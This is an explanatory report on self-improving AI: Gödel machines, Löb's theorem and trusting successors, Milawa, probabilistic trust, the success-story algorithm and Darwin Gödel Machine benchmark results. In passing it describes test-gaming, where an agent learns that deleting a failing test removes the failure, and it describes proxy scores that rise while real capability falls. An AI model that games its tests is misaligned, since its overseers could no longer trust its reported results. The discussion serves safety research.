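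*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic checker can always tell whether a candidate program is an improvement on the current one. Suppose that success means printing 1, that the current program prints 0, and that such a checker exists. A candidate could then run the checker on itself and print 0 if the checker accepts it, or 1 if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. The paper proves that this is also true of checkers that use random numbers, even if they are allowed to be wrong a third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover checkers that consult a person.

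The Gödel machine avoids this contradiction because it doesn't have to decide whether each candidate is an improvement. It accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, and Moser and colleagues showed that it therefore misses infinitely many others. A program can list all the improvements that have proofs, but no program can list every real improvement, because in some cases it would have to confirm that the current program runs forever without producing an answer. If only finitely many were missing from the list of provable improvements, somebody could add them by hand and get a complete list, which is impossible.

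Schmidhuber replied that Rice's theorem deals with infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Researchers also regularly prove useful theorems about particular programs. This seems right, and Moser and colleagues' paper supports it. They proved that if there are finitely many candidates and each test has a time limit, a program can test them all and find one that improves the time-limited score whenever one exists. The self-defeating candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the entire checker inside itself, which would exceed the time limit.

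Schmidhuber also replied that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much about it either. This reply is less convincing, because people can try the rewrite and keep it if it works. A Gödel machine can do the same only if its axioms allow it to draw a conclusion from the trial.

### Axioms that misdescribe the world

A Gödel machine can follow its rules and still damage itself if an axiom is false. The hardware axioms might state that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it, but on a real computer, radiation or a faulty chip occasionally flips a bit. If the machine reads the flipped bit with state2theorem, its observation contradicts its axioms. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including a harmful one.

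Schmidhuber suggested that a realistic machine should use probabilistic axioms, because physical hardware makes errors. Its theorems would then hold with some probability, and a surprising observation would not necessarily produce a contradiction. But the probabilities can still be wrong. The machine can replace its axioms only if it can prove from the existing ones that doing so is better, which is little help when the existing ones are wrong.

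A designer can reduce the risk by assuming less. Environment axioms that allow any pattern of events a computer could generate would rarely exclude the truth. But weak assumptions make useful proofs harder to find. One of Schmidhuber's examples of a short proof depends on a very strong assumption. The solver begins with an extremely long period of preparation, and the axioms describe a world in which it is best to press a lever repeatedly. The machine can quickly prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever, and the proof would be just as short if the axioms were wrong about the lever.

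### The cost of looking

Even if a proof exists, the machine has to find it. Schmidhuber's initial searcher favours short proof techniques by giving a technique w with l instructions the weight P(w) = K^(−l), where K is the number of possible instructions. In each phase i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs every technique whose weight is at least 2^(−i), for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. If the right technique needs f steps, the whole search takes a number of steps proportional to f ÷ P(w).

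Schmidhuber proved that this search has the best possible order of growth, because the factor 1 ÷ P(w) stays the same as problems get harder. But the factor can be enormous. If there are 20 possible instructions and the technique is 30 instructions long, the factor is 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹. At a billion steps per second, the search would take around 10³⁰ seconds for each step of the successful technique, more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

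Earlier universal search methods have the same problem, and Schmidhuber criticised them for it. He argued that a Gödel machine, unlike those methods, can rewrite its searcher to remove the slowdown. But the slow initial searcher has to find that first rewrite. He ended the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine need not derive them. In an essay on the history and future of AI, *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) conceded that universal methods were not yet practical because their initial overhead could be large. He asked whether practical variants of the Gödel machine might take off around 2031.

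### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's own group tried to build a Gödel machine. In the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described the machine as a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them. He had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself. Sleight splits the computer's work into tiny blocks, so a program on an ordinary desktop has about 50 million chances per second to stop and examine itself.

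Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved. He was still working on how to describe the effects of the system's instructions in a form the system could reason about. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers could analyse running code that included the prover itself. He doubted that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for it to improve, and thought AI systems might need a long period of teaching, testing and correction.

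The most recent work is theoretical. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, designed a program that simulates its own code for a limited time, evaluates the result and modifies itself. They proved that if the evaluator accepts only target theorems and a proof searcher proposes the modifications, the program makes the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine. The axioms and the utility function still have to come from outside the program.

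Most systems now called Gödel machines no longer require proof that a change will help. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the Darwin, Huxley and Red Queen Gödel machines as successors that still modify themselves but rely on empirical or learned improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces each proof with a statistical certificate, on the grounds that proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems whose measured performance is noisy.

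### Is proof "impossible in practice"?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues wrote in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that, for most changes, proving a benefit is "impossible in practice" without restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is giving a coding agent more tools. Whether this helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the agent's tasks, even though extra tools seem certain to help. A testing tool designed for one setup might confuse an agent that works with others.

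In that example, a faster theorem prover wouldn't help, because nobody can write down the theorem it should prove or the axioms it should start from. The claim that proof is impractical therefore combines the difficulty of formally stating what counts as better with the difficulty of finding a proof of a given statement, and only the second became much easier in 2026.

Much of the progress involves Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which a small core program checks every step. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for showing that programs meet their specifications. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the bottleneck for leading models. Cheap models can now do much of this work; for example, Claude Sonnet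 5.5, set to low effort, proved the fifty hardest theorems.

The cost of automated proof is falling elsewhere too. *VERITAS* (2026) reports that attempting all 244 theorems in a benchmark cost $1.44 with one inexpensive model and $2.25 with another, less than a cent per theorem. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that solved more problems than its rivals on five benchmarks. On problems the rivals also solved, it cut costs by up to 30.9%.

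A designer could use such a prover in a Gödel machine, because the optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher. The machine would still check each proof in the same way, so the prover's mistakes would waste time but wouldn't let an invalid proof through. However, part of the target theorem would be harder to prove, because the machine has to compare switching now with whatever its searcher would find later, and it is very difficult to prove what a large language model will find. This matters less for a change like the faster subroutine, because the same searcher keeps running afterward.

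Benchmark costs probably understate what it would cost a self-improving system to prove that its changes will help, because benchmark theorems normally have proofs and many proposed changes will have none. When a search fails, the system can't tell whether the change is bad or the proof is just hard to find. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) noted that proof-writing systems can be prohibitively expensive because they spend so much on failed attempts. The researchers cut the cost by an average of 28.2% on problems from a university mathematics competition by predicting when to abandon an attempt and start again with a different plan.

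Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with the second difficulty. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how far its success carries over to customers' software, for which people have to write the specifications from scratch. A sorting program has a short specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Nobody has a comparable definition of a better coding agent. Even with one, a proof would need the axioms about the language model's behaviour that were missing for the editing tool. There is no known general method for proving that a model will give good answers to inputs nobody has seen yet, even though its weights and code determine its output for a given input and set of random numbers.

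A designer can use a formal stand-in for what they want, such as the number of benchmark tasks solved within a time limit. The machine can then prove that a change raises that number, but this may not be what the designer wanted. Moser and colleagues constructed a simple case in which a program can solve ten tasks but is too slow to finish any of them within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the time-limited score could prove that each update increased its utility. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

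Proof is still impossible in practice for most changes to an agent's tools, instructions or weights. It can be practical for changes meant to preserve behaviour, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that gives the same output. AI provers can increasingly establish that two pieces of code are equivalent, at a price many developers could afford. Proving that the new code runs faster on a real chip would still require an accurate formal model of the chip, and timing the code is usually much easier.

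## Can an AI trust proofs about a successor that reasons as it does?

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher needs a reason to rely on proofs that the new searcher has not found yet. Their reliability is hard to prove, even if the new searcher uses the same axioms and rules of logic as the old one. This difficulty, which researchers at MIRI named the Löbian obstacle, follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

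### Approving a successor without predicting it

People who build a machine that outperforms them cannot predict everything it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had a well-founded, abstract belief that it would look for winning moves and be good at finding them. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict.

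A self-modifying agent is in the same position as the programmers, because it would have little use for a successor whose every action it could work out beforehand. It can still prove general statements about the successor. For example, it might read a robot's control program and prove that the motors move only when the program has received a valid proof that the movement is safe. That statement covers every movement the robot could make, so the agent doesn't have to predict any of them.

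An agent also needs Vingean reflection to rely on its own future thoughts. A chess player who decides to think for another minute assumes the new thoughts will be aimed at winning, but can't yet know what they will be. So the problem arises even for a system that never rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, formalized this problem. They studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, like a pattern of repeated tiles. An agent that can't approve a near copy of itself probably can't approve an improved version.

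### Two agents with the same axioms

Suppose a coding agent performs an action only if it has proved, in a formal theory T, that the action will not destroy any user's files. Let Safe(a) mean "action a destroys no user's files" and □φ mean "T contains a proof of φ". The agent has designed a successor with the same rule, the same theory and a much faster theorem prover. Starting the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that this action is safe.

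1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that, for every action a, if the successor performs a, then □Safe(a).
2. What it needs to prove is that, for every action a, if the successor performs a, then Safe(a).
3. To get from one to the other, it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a). That is, if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Step 3 looks like a formality, but Löb's theorem rules it out in most cases. The theorem applies to any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list:

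If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. Let d be the action of wiping a user's home folder. T should not prove Safe(d), and if it doesn't, it can't prove □Safe(d) → Safe(d) either. Even if the agent has a proof that d is unsafe, it can't prove that its successor will never find a proof that d is safe. That would amount to proving that T contains no contradictions, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

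For a harmless action, such as saving a backup, the agent can prove the implication by proving directly that the action is safe. But it would have to do this separately for each action the successor might take, which is the work it was building the successor to do.

All of T's theorems may still be true, and the agent's designers may have excellent reasons to think so. But the agent can't use those reasons, because its rule accepts only proofs in T. The designers also can't simply add □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ. If □ refers to provability in the enlarged theory, every φ becomes provable by Löb's theorem, including the false ones.

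### Why Löb's theorem is true

The proof uses a statement about its own provability, much like the ones Gödel constructed. For any φ, there is a statement L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The proof also needs three facts about T. If T proves x, then T proves □x. For every x, T proves □x → □□x. For every x and y, T proves that □(x → y) and □x together imply □y.

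Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T can prove the matching statement about provability, □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Since T also proves □L → □□L, it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the supposition, this gives a proof of □L → φ.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves □L.
7. From lines 4 and 6, T proves φ.

Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T is consistent", and if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1.

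### Successors with weaker theories

The obstacle disappears if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself. But this successor can't approve another agent that uses T₀. If the same construction is repeated up to T₁₀₀, an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, each using the theory one level below the last, before approvals stop.

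The line of successors would still end if the first agent used a theory that justifies trusting Tₙ for every whole number n. That agent would have to give its successor some particular Tₙ, and if n were a billion, the line would end after another billion steps. The ordinals provide longer infinite scales, but every descending series of ordinals also ends after finitely many steps.

A countdown from 100 might be enough if Christiano is right that only tens of self-modifications matter, and if the agent drops a level only when it modifies itself. It would run out much sooner if the agent also dropped a level each time it had to justify relying on its own later reasoning.

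Each drop also leaves the successor able to prove less mathematics, even though it was supposed to be an improvement. A Goodstein sequence is a series of whole numbers, produced by a simple rule, that typically grows enormously before falling to 0. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, but it can't prove that all such sequences do. Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that its theorems are true can prove the general result, so an agent that gives up those axioms can no longer prove it.

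### Keeping the theory's strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for ways to give every successor at least a fixed level of strength. One idea is an endless series of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, in which each Uₙ has axioms stating that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. The simple version fails because raising every index by one turns any proof in U₀ into a proof in U₁, and U₀ can prove that this works. U₀ can therefore prove that its own theorems are true, so by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

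The repair adds a condition to Uₙ, which now states that Uₙ₊₁'s theorems are true if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. A program can check this for any particular n, but the theories can't prove it for every n, because that would mean proving that set theory is consistent. The index-raising argument therefore no longer works, and an agent can approve a line of successors that never falls below a fixed strength. Unfortunately, U₀ also proves that some number does encode a proof of such a contradiction, so an agent that relied on U₀ would have to accept something that almost every mathematician thinks is false.

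Another construction adds a symbol k, which stands for a whole number that the agent doesn't know. Its new axioms have the form

if k > 0 and the theory proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1).

The designers restate the agent's goal as "destroy no user's files for the next k steps". When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, which is enough because the parent has used one step to build the successor. If k is 0, the goal is met automatically because no steps remain.

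The axioms cause no contradiction. They are trivially true if k is 0, and if they are true when k is n, then everything the theory proves is true for n, so the axioms are also true for n + 1. People outside the system can therefore make k as large as they like and conclude that the line of successors is safe for any number of steps. The agent can't draw that conclusion. From its point of view, k is counting down from an unknown number, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number.

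These constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't make tiling impossible. Neither is a plausible design for a working agent, since both depend on giving the agent a strange belief that happens to block one argument.

### A theorem prover that replaced its own checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his 2009 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, replaces part of itself without any such belief. About half of its 1,700-line core is a proof checker, which accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. Such proofs are extremely long, so Milawa has a command called switch that replaces the checker with a more powerful one.

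Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe the condition for a switch. The user must prove a "fidelity claim" about the new checker, and the checker now in use must accept the proof. Slightly simplified, the claim is

for every x, if New accepts x, then there is a proof p such that Original accepts p, and p has the same conclusion as x.

A new checker may use shortcuts, but it may accept only what the original checker could have proved the long way. For example, one later checker can calculate in a single step that the factorial of 5 is 120. To justify this shortcut, Davis wrote a slower version that produces the full proof, and proved that it always succeeds. Moore explained in *Milawa* that nobody then has to generate the full proof, because the system has established that one exists.

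Milawa goes through a series of these replacements, from Level 2, which adds rules for words such as "and" and "or", to Level 11, which can carry out a whole proof strategy as one step. The project's page, *Milawa*, explains that Davis called it "self-verifying" because the finished prover found the proofs that each new checker was sound, and wrote them out in a form that the original checker could check. It does not matter that the prover was helping to verify itself, because the checker examines only the proof.

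Löb's theorem doesn't block the fidelity claim. It restricts proofs of □φ → φ, which go from "φ is provable" to "φ is true". The fidelity claim goes from "New accepts φ" to "Original could prove φ", so it is only about provability. The further step from provability to truth never appears as a theorem in Milawa's logic. Milawa's code adds whatever the current checker accepts to its list of theorems, and people have to decide whether that is justified.

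The coding agent could do something similar. In step 1, it proved that its successor will perform only actions that T proves safe. If its rule for approving successors required only this proof, it could start the successor. Designers who believe T's theorems could conclude that the successor is safe, although the agent could not.

This solution has several drawbacks. The most obvious is that no replacement can prove anything that the original couldn't prove in principle. Each one makes proofs shorter, but Milawa can't switch to a stronger logic, however good the reasons for it.

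The switch command also has to stay the same. Suppose a new version of Milawa could bring its own switch command. The old version would have to prove that every checker the new one later installs will be faithful, using only the fact that the new version will first have proved it faithful. This again requires going from "provable" to "true", so the same obstacle applies. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on this harder case, in which a system can replace itself along with its replacement mechanism. They used the proof assistant HOL4, where a system can justify its own reasoning by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist, but can't use the same assumption again one level down. To let the system repeat this kind of reasoning, they used a technique related to the unknown number k.

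Finally, someone has to establish that the starting point can be trusted. Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, relied on mathematicians reading the first checker, which is simple enough for people to examine. Davis and Myreen later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its core implements the logic correctly, and that the 8,200 lines of machine code beneath it run the core correctly. This was possible because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, just as T₁ can verify T₀ because it is stronger. In a shorter account of the same work, Myreen and Davis (2014) reported finding mistakes in the implementation, but none that would let Milawa prove a false statement. The proof does not cover faulty hardware.

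Milawa has an easier task than most self-modifying agents would, because its standard, "accept only what the original checker could prove," can be stated exactly within the system. A standard such as "destroy no user's files" is much harder to define, and proving that an agent meets it requires a model of the world outside the program.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

An agent could also avoid the obstacle by not demanding proof. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to judge that its successor's conclusions are very likely to be right without being able to prove it. Armstrong did not show that any particular kind of agent would approve its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines one agent as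 trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance.

Many ordinary decision rules fail this test even when an agent is judging its own later self. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

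Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes the conflict. The agent always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, it chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues proved that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its results depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. This is because, for any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one and is worth just as much.

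They did not find this result very satisfying, because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do and so isn't relying on a later self to think. Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses each response separately and doesn't know in advance what it will choose. The theorem requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later response is worth the same as making the same outward move now and giving that response later without being forced |
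| Limited self-modification | Each modification changes one response and can't force further modifications |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whatever has the highest expected utility |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination with an ordinary move now |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its own later choice, made as part of the best combination, to be worth at least as much as any specific response it could name now |

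Fairness implies that forcing a later response is worth no more than the best specific pair of moves, one now and one later. The last three assumptions imply that the agent can expect at least as much if it makes its best ordinary move now and chooses its later move when the time comes. So it cannot expect to gain by forcing its later response.

Coordination is a real restriction, because an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, then choosing red pays an expected $4.50 and choosing green an expected $1. It may therefore choose red both times, though it would earn more if it could modify itself to choose green both times.

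Demski and colleagues called their proofs sketches and acknowledged that faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. They compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. That comes close to the detailed prediction that Vingean reflection is meant to avoid. The agent must also have accurate expectations about its own expectations, and the known methods for this are not practical to compute.

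The theorem also doesn't address the coding agent's original problem. An agent that always finds the action with the highest expected utility wouldn't benefit from a faster prover, so the model excludes successors that reason better. Trust in this sense doesn't show that an agent is safe either, since an agent with harmful goals could satisfy all five assumptions.

Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem has to cover agents that lack the time to work out everything their beliefs imply. They propose starting from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved. Early on, those probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for a decision theory that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. So far they have conjectures about how to fix this, but no theorem.

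Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. Demski also thinks it is a mistake to require a proof that every action is safe, and that it would be better to prove that the whole system has some safety properties and keeps them under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for understanding how agents can cooperate. Very few people work on any of this, and Demski thinks the theorems are a long way from giving developers practical advice.

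### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Critics of MIRI's work asked for a plausible example of a self-modification that Löb's theorem would prevent. The obstacle arises for an AI that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory, and the leading AI systems do not work that way. Like Steinhardt, the critics also pointed to human minds, which evolution produced without solving the problem. Engineers might likewise get past it without noticing it.

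Defenders replied that the argument from evolution would also have counted against formalising mathematics, which was worthwhile even though people were already fairly good at mathematics. They added that a precisely stated problem is valuable in a field that has few of them, even if the first version is unrealistic. Real hardware doesn't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem applies to provers with limited time and memory.

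The critics seem right that building a capable self-improving system doesn't require overcoming the Löbian obstacle. Solving it also seems unlikely to make today's systems safer, because the missing axioms about language models are a much larger gap. The defenders have shown a more limited result. The coding agent knew its successor's code, shared its axioms and had an exact goal, but it still needed a reason from outside its theory to rely on the successor's conclusions. People who rely on informal reasoning also need such a reason, and they usually take it from past experience.

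### Systems that rely on tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems keep changes that do well in tests. They don't have to prove anything about their successors, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit them, but they can depend on a very similar assumption. Suppose a candidate solves more programming tasks than the incumbent and will also decide which later changes to adopt. Replacing the incumbent makes sense only if most of the changes the candidate will accept are good. This assumption has the same form as □φ → φ, with "the candidate accepts it" in place of "T proves it". Designers who work with benchmark scores can rely on it without stating it, whereas those who work with proofs have to state it and then find that it can't be proved.

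Designers can at least test the assumption. They might give the candidate a set of past changes whose effects are known, and count how often it accepts the bad ones. This would be evidence about its judgement, which the coding agent had no way to use, though it would be weaker evidence about changes unlike those in the set. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent self-modification is good, because at any time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

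Like Milawa's fixed switch command, a protected evaluator avoids part of the problem because no successor ever decides what to adopt, so nobody has to rely on a successor's judgement about that. But the evaluator then has to be good enough to judge systems far more capable than the ones its designers had in mind, and it can't improve along with them. Demski also worries about designs that fix the outer level and let a learning process change everything inside it. Without understanding what the process has learned, nobody knows how to rule out that it contains agents with their own preferences about self-improvement.

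## How do systems improve themselves by trial and error, and how well does it work?

Systems that rely on tests avoid the logical obstacles to proof, and their supporters see other reasons to prefer them. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) argued in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* that a proof may be worth little even if a system finds one. Schmidhuber and Steunebrink both knew the proof-based approach well, since Schmidhuber had invented the Gödel machine and Steunebrink had tried to build one.

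Their main objection was that a proof holds only under its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always idealised and incomplete. Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funded the work, that an agent will never have enough time, energy or information to act optimally. The 2016 paper added that most researchers study whether an agent can approve a given change and ignore where the change came from. Unless designers have the foresight to write very powerful axioms, finding good changes by proof probably takes too many resources.

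Like proofs, tests depend on assumptions, because a test result is useful only if future tasks resemble the tested ones. But a theorem gives the system no reason to recheck a change, while a system that keeps scoring its changes can detect when one stops working and undo it.

### Changes on probation

Steunebrink and his co-authors proposed a class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI. An EXPAI system stores its knowledge in many small pieces called granules, each of which connects a situation and an action to a likely outcome. The system can run a granule forwards to predict what will happen, or backwards to work out how to reach a goal. Because granules determine everything the system does, adding or deleting one is a self-modification.

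In the workshop slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) required these modifications to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. For example, suppose a coding agent notices that its tests failed after it ran a program that tidies up code. It adds a granule, with very low confidence, stating that the tidying program breaks the tests. At first the agent uses the granule only to make predictions, which it compares with what happens. If the predictions keep coming true, its confidence rises and the granule starts to influence what the agent does. If they don't, the agent eventually deletes the granule, which has never affected its behaviour. Steunebrink described this as a backward-looking "proof" of improvement.

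A bad idea therefore does very little damage. However, confidence depends on how well a granule predicts, and an accurate prediction can still lead to a harmful action. For example, "deleting a failing test makes the failure go away" would earn very high confidence. Steunebrink and colleagues recognised that keeping a system's knowledge sound is different from keeping its actions acceptable. To keep its actions acceptable, they relied on goals and constraints that people can revise, and on teachers who test the system under growing pressure before it becomes too powerful to control. They also assumed that the world has regularities to learn and is not too deceptive, especially early on.

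The 2016 paper cites an existing system, AERA, as a proof of concept but reports no experiments. Most current agents don't have a period in which a change is used only to make predictions before it can affect what they do. If a language-model agent adds a line to its permanent instructions, the line can affect every task from then on.

### Undoing what has not paid off

The success-story algorithm is an earlier and more precise way of rating changes over time. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) designed it for a learner that has a single life and cannot restart to compare two versions of itself (*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*).

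Before each change, the learner saves whatever it is about to overwrite. Now and then it runs a check, which ends by recording a checkpoint with the current time and the total reward so far, R(t). At each check, the learner works out its average reward per step since the latest checkpoint, and compares this with the average since the checkpoint before that. If the first average isn't higher, the learner undoes every change it has made since the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison one checkpoint further back. The surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂, …, tₖ then satisfy

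R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ).

In words, reward has come in faster since each surviving checkpoint than since the one before it.

Suppose a learner has a total reward of 20 at step 100, records a checkpoint and makes change A. At step 200 the total is 50. The learner has averaged 0.3 per step since A, more than its lifetime average of 0.25, so it keeps A, records another checkpoint and makes change B. At step 300 the total is 70. The learner has averaged 0.2 since B, less than the 0.25 it has averaged since A, so it undoes B. It keeps A because 0.25 is more than its lifetime average of 0.23.

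The result depends on when the check happens. Suppose the learner had skipped the check at step 300 and made a further change, C, which brought in 60 over the next 100 steps. At step 400 the average since B would be 0.4, compared with 0.37 since A, so the learner would keep both B and C. Keeping B would be right if it had made C possible, but wrong if C had succeeded in spite of it. Schmidhuber and his co-authors let the learner's own policy influence when checks happen, since nobody can know in advance how long a change will take to show its benefits.

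One test of the success-story algorithm used a maze of 23 by 23 squares, where a program had to guide an agent to a growing set of goals. A search procedure tried out programs, starting with short and probable ones. Whenever it found a solution, it made the instructions in that solution more probable in later searches. This helped with similar goals, but it could also bias the search too strongly towards old solutions. After the fifth goal, for example, the search favoured that goal's shortest solution so heavily that it had trouble finding a solution for the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the changes to the probabilities.

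When the learner carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, the algorithm cut the total search from about 1.8 million steps to 870,000. At the end, only about 6% as many changes were still in force as without the algorithm. When the learner started afresh with each new set, the figure was 16%. So most of the changes the learner made after its successes didn't hold up.

The algorithm has only one history to learn from, so it can't distinguish a good change from a lucky period. If the tasks become easier after a harmful change, the algorithm keeps the change. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm generalises from a single experience and doesn't guarantee steady improvement or the best final policy. Today's software agents are easier to evaluate because a developer can copy them and give every copy the same tasks.

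### Two sets of programming tasks

Most of the evidence on self-improving agents comes from two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must fix it by editing the code, often in several files. Hidden tests then check the fix. Researchers mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have confirmed are solvable.

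Polyglot covers six programming languages, including C++, Rust and Python. Most of its tasks involve writing a solution from scratch in one file. It is less well known than SWE-bench, so its tasks are less likely to be in language models' training data.

Both benchmarks give a clear result for each task, can run without human supervision, and test the skill a coding agent uses to edit itself.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

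The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a deliberately simple agent that has a language model, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that, like the one in the earlier example, can only show or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps.

**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive at random, but favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

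w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Every agent always has some chance of being picked.

**Diagnosing a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. Each change therefore has a stated rationale, but the later steps never check whether the rationale is right.

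**Editing the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces the candidate.

**Testing in stages.** The candidate first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a candidate that solves over 40% of the 60 tasks so far and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 140 further tasks. Staging the tests saves money because most candidates never reach the longest one.

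**Archiving.** The system keeps every candidate that runs and can still edit code, even if it does worse than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, about 51% of candidates met this standard.

A candidate can thus enter the archive with evidence that it still works, even if there is no evidence that it is an improvement. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent. This very permissive rule suits a sandboxed search, and people can apply a stricter one when they choose an agent for users.

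### What eighty rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about the same as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent solved 38.0% of the small sample of Polyglot tasks used in the search, so part of the gain on that sample didn't carry over to the full benchmark.

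A human engineer might have suggested many of the changes. The agents learned to view selected lines and replace specific pieces of text. They also started to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

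Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by changing one part at a time. The Polyglot figures here are for the small sample.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
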